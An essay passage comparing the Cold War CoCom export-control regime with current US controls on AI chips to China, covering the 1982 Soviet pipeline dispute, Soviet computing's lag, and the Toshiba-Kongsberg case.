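No committee like CoCom exists today. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over one another's exports. Washington instead negotiates with each ally and uses the foreign direct product rule to reach companies abroad. It tried something similar in 1982, when President Reagan barred European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan dropped the ban within five months. The chip rules have lasted longer, partly because ASML and TSMC can't easily replace their American parts and software.

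The Soviet Union also bought much less Western technology than China does, and it had far less control over the supply of rare earths. Western companies therefore lost less business by obeying CoCom, and Moscow had fewer ways to retaliate against their governments.

Soviet computer manufacturers had captive customers for decades and still fell further behind. Their record weakens the objection that export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, because it shows that captive demand alone doesn't make good products. But a planned economy gave those manufacturers little reason to improve, whereas Huawei, Alibaba and Cambricon compete for the same buyers. The comparison also makes CoCom, the Western export-control regime of the Cold War, look more effective than it was, since Soviet industry would have lagged even without controls.

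Small violations weaken today's controls less than they weakened CoCom's, because AI development needs chips by the tens of thousands. A Chinese laboratory gains almost nothing by smuggling in a handful of H200s. In the early 1980s, by contrast, Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by supplying a handful of computer-controlled milling machines to a Soviet shipyard, and the Pentagon said these were enough to make quieter submarine propellers.
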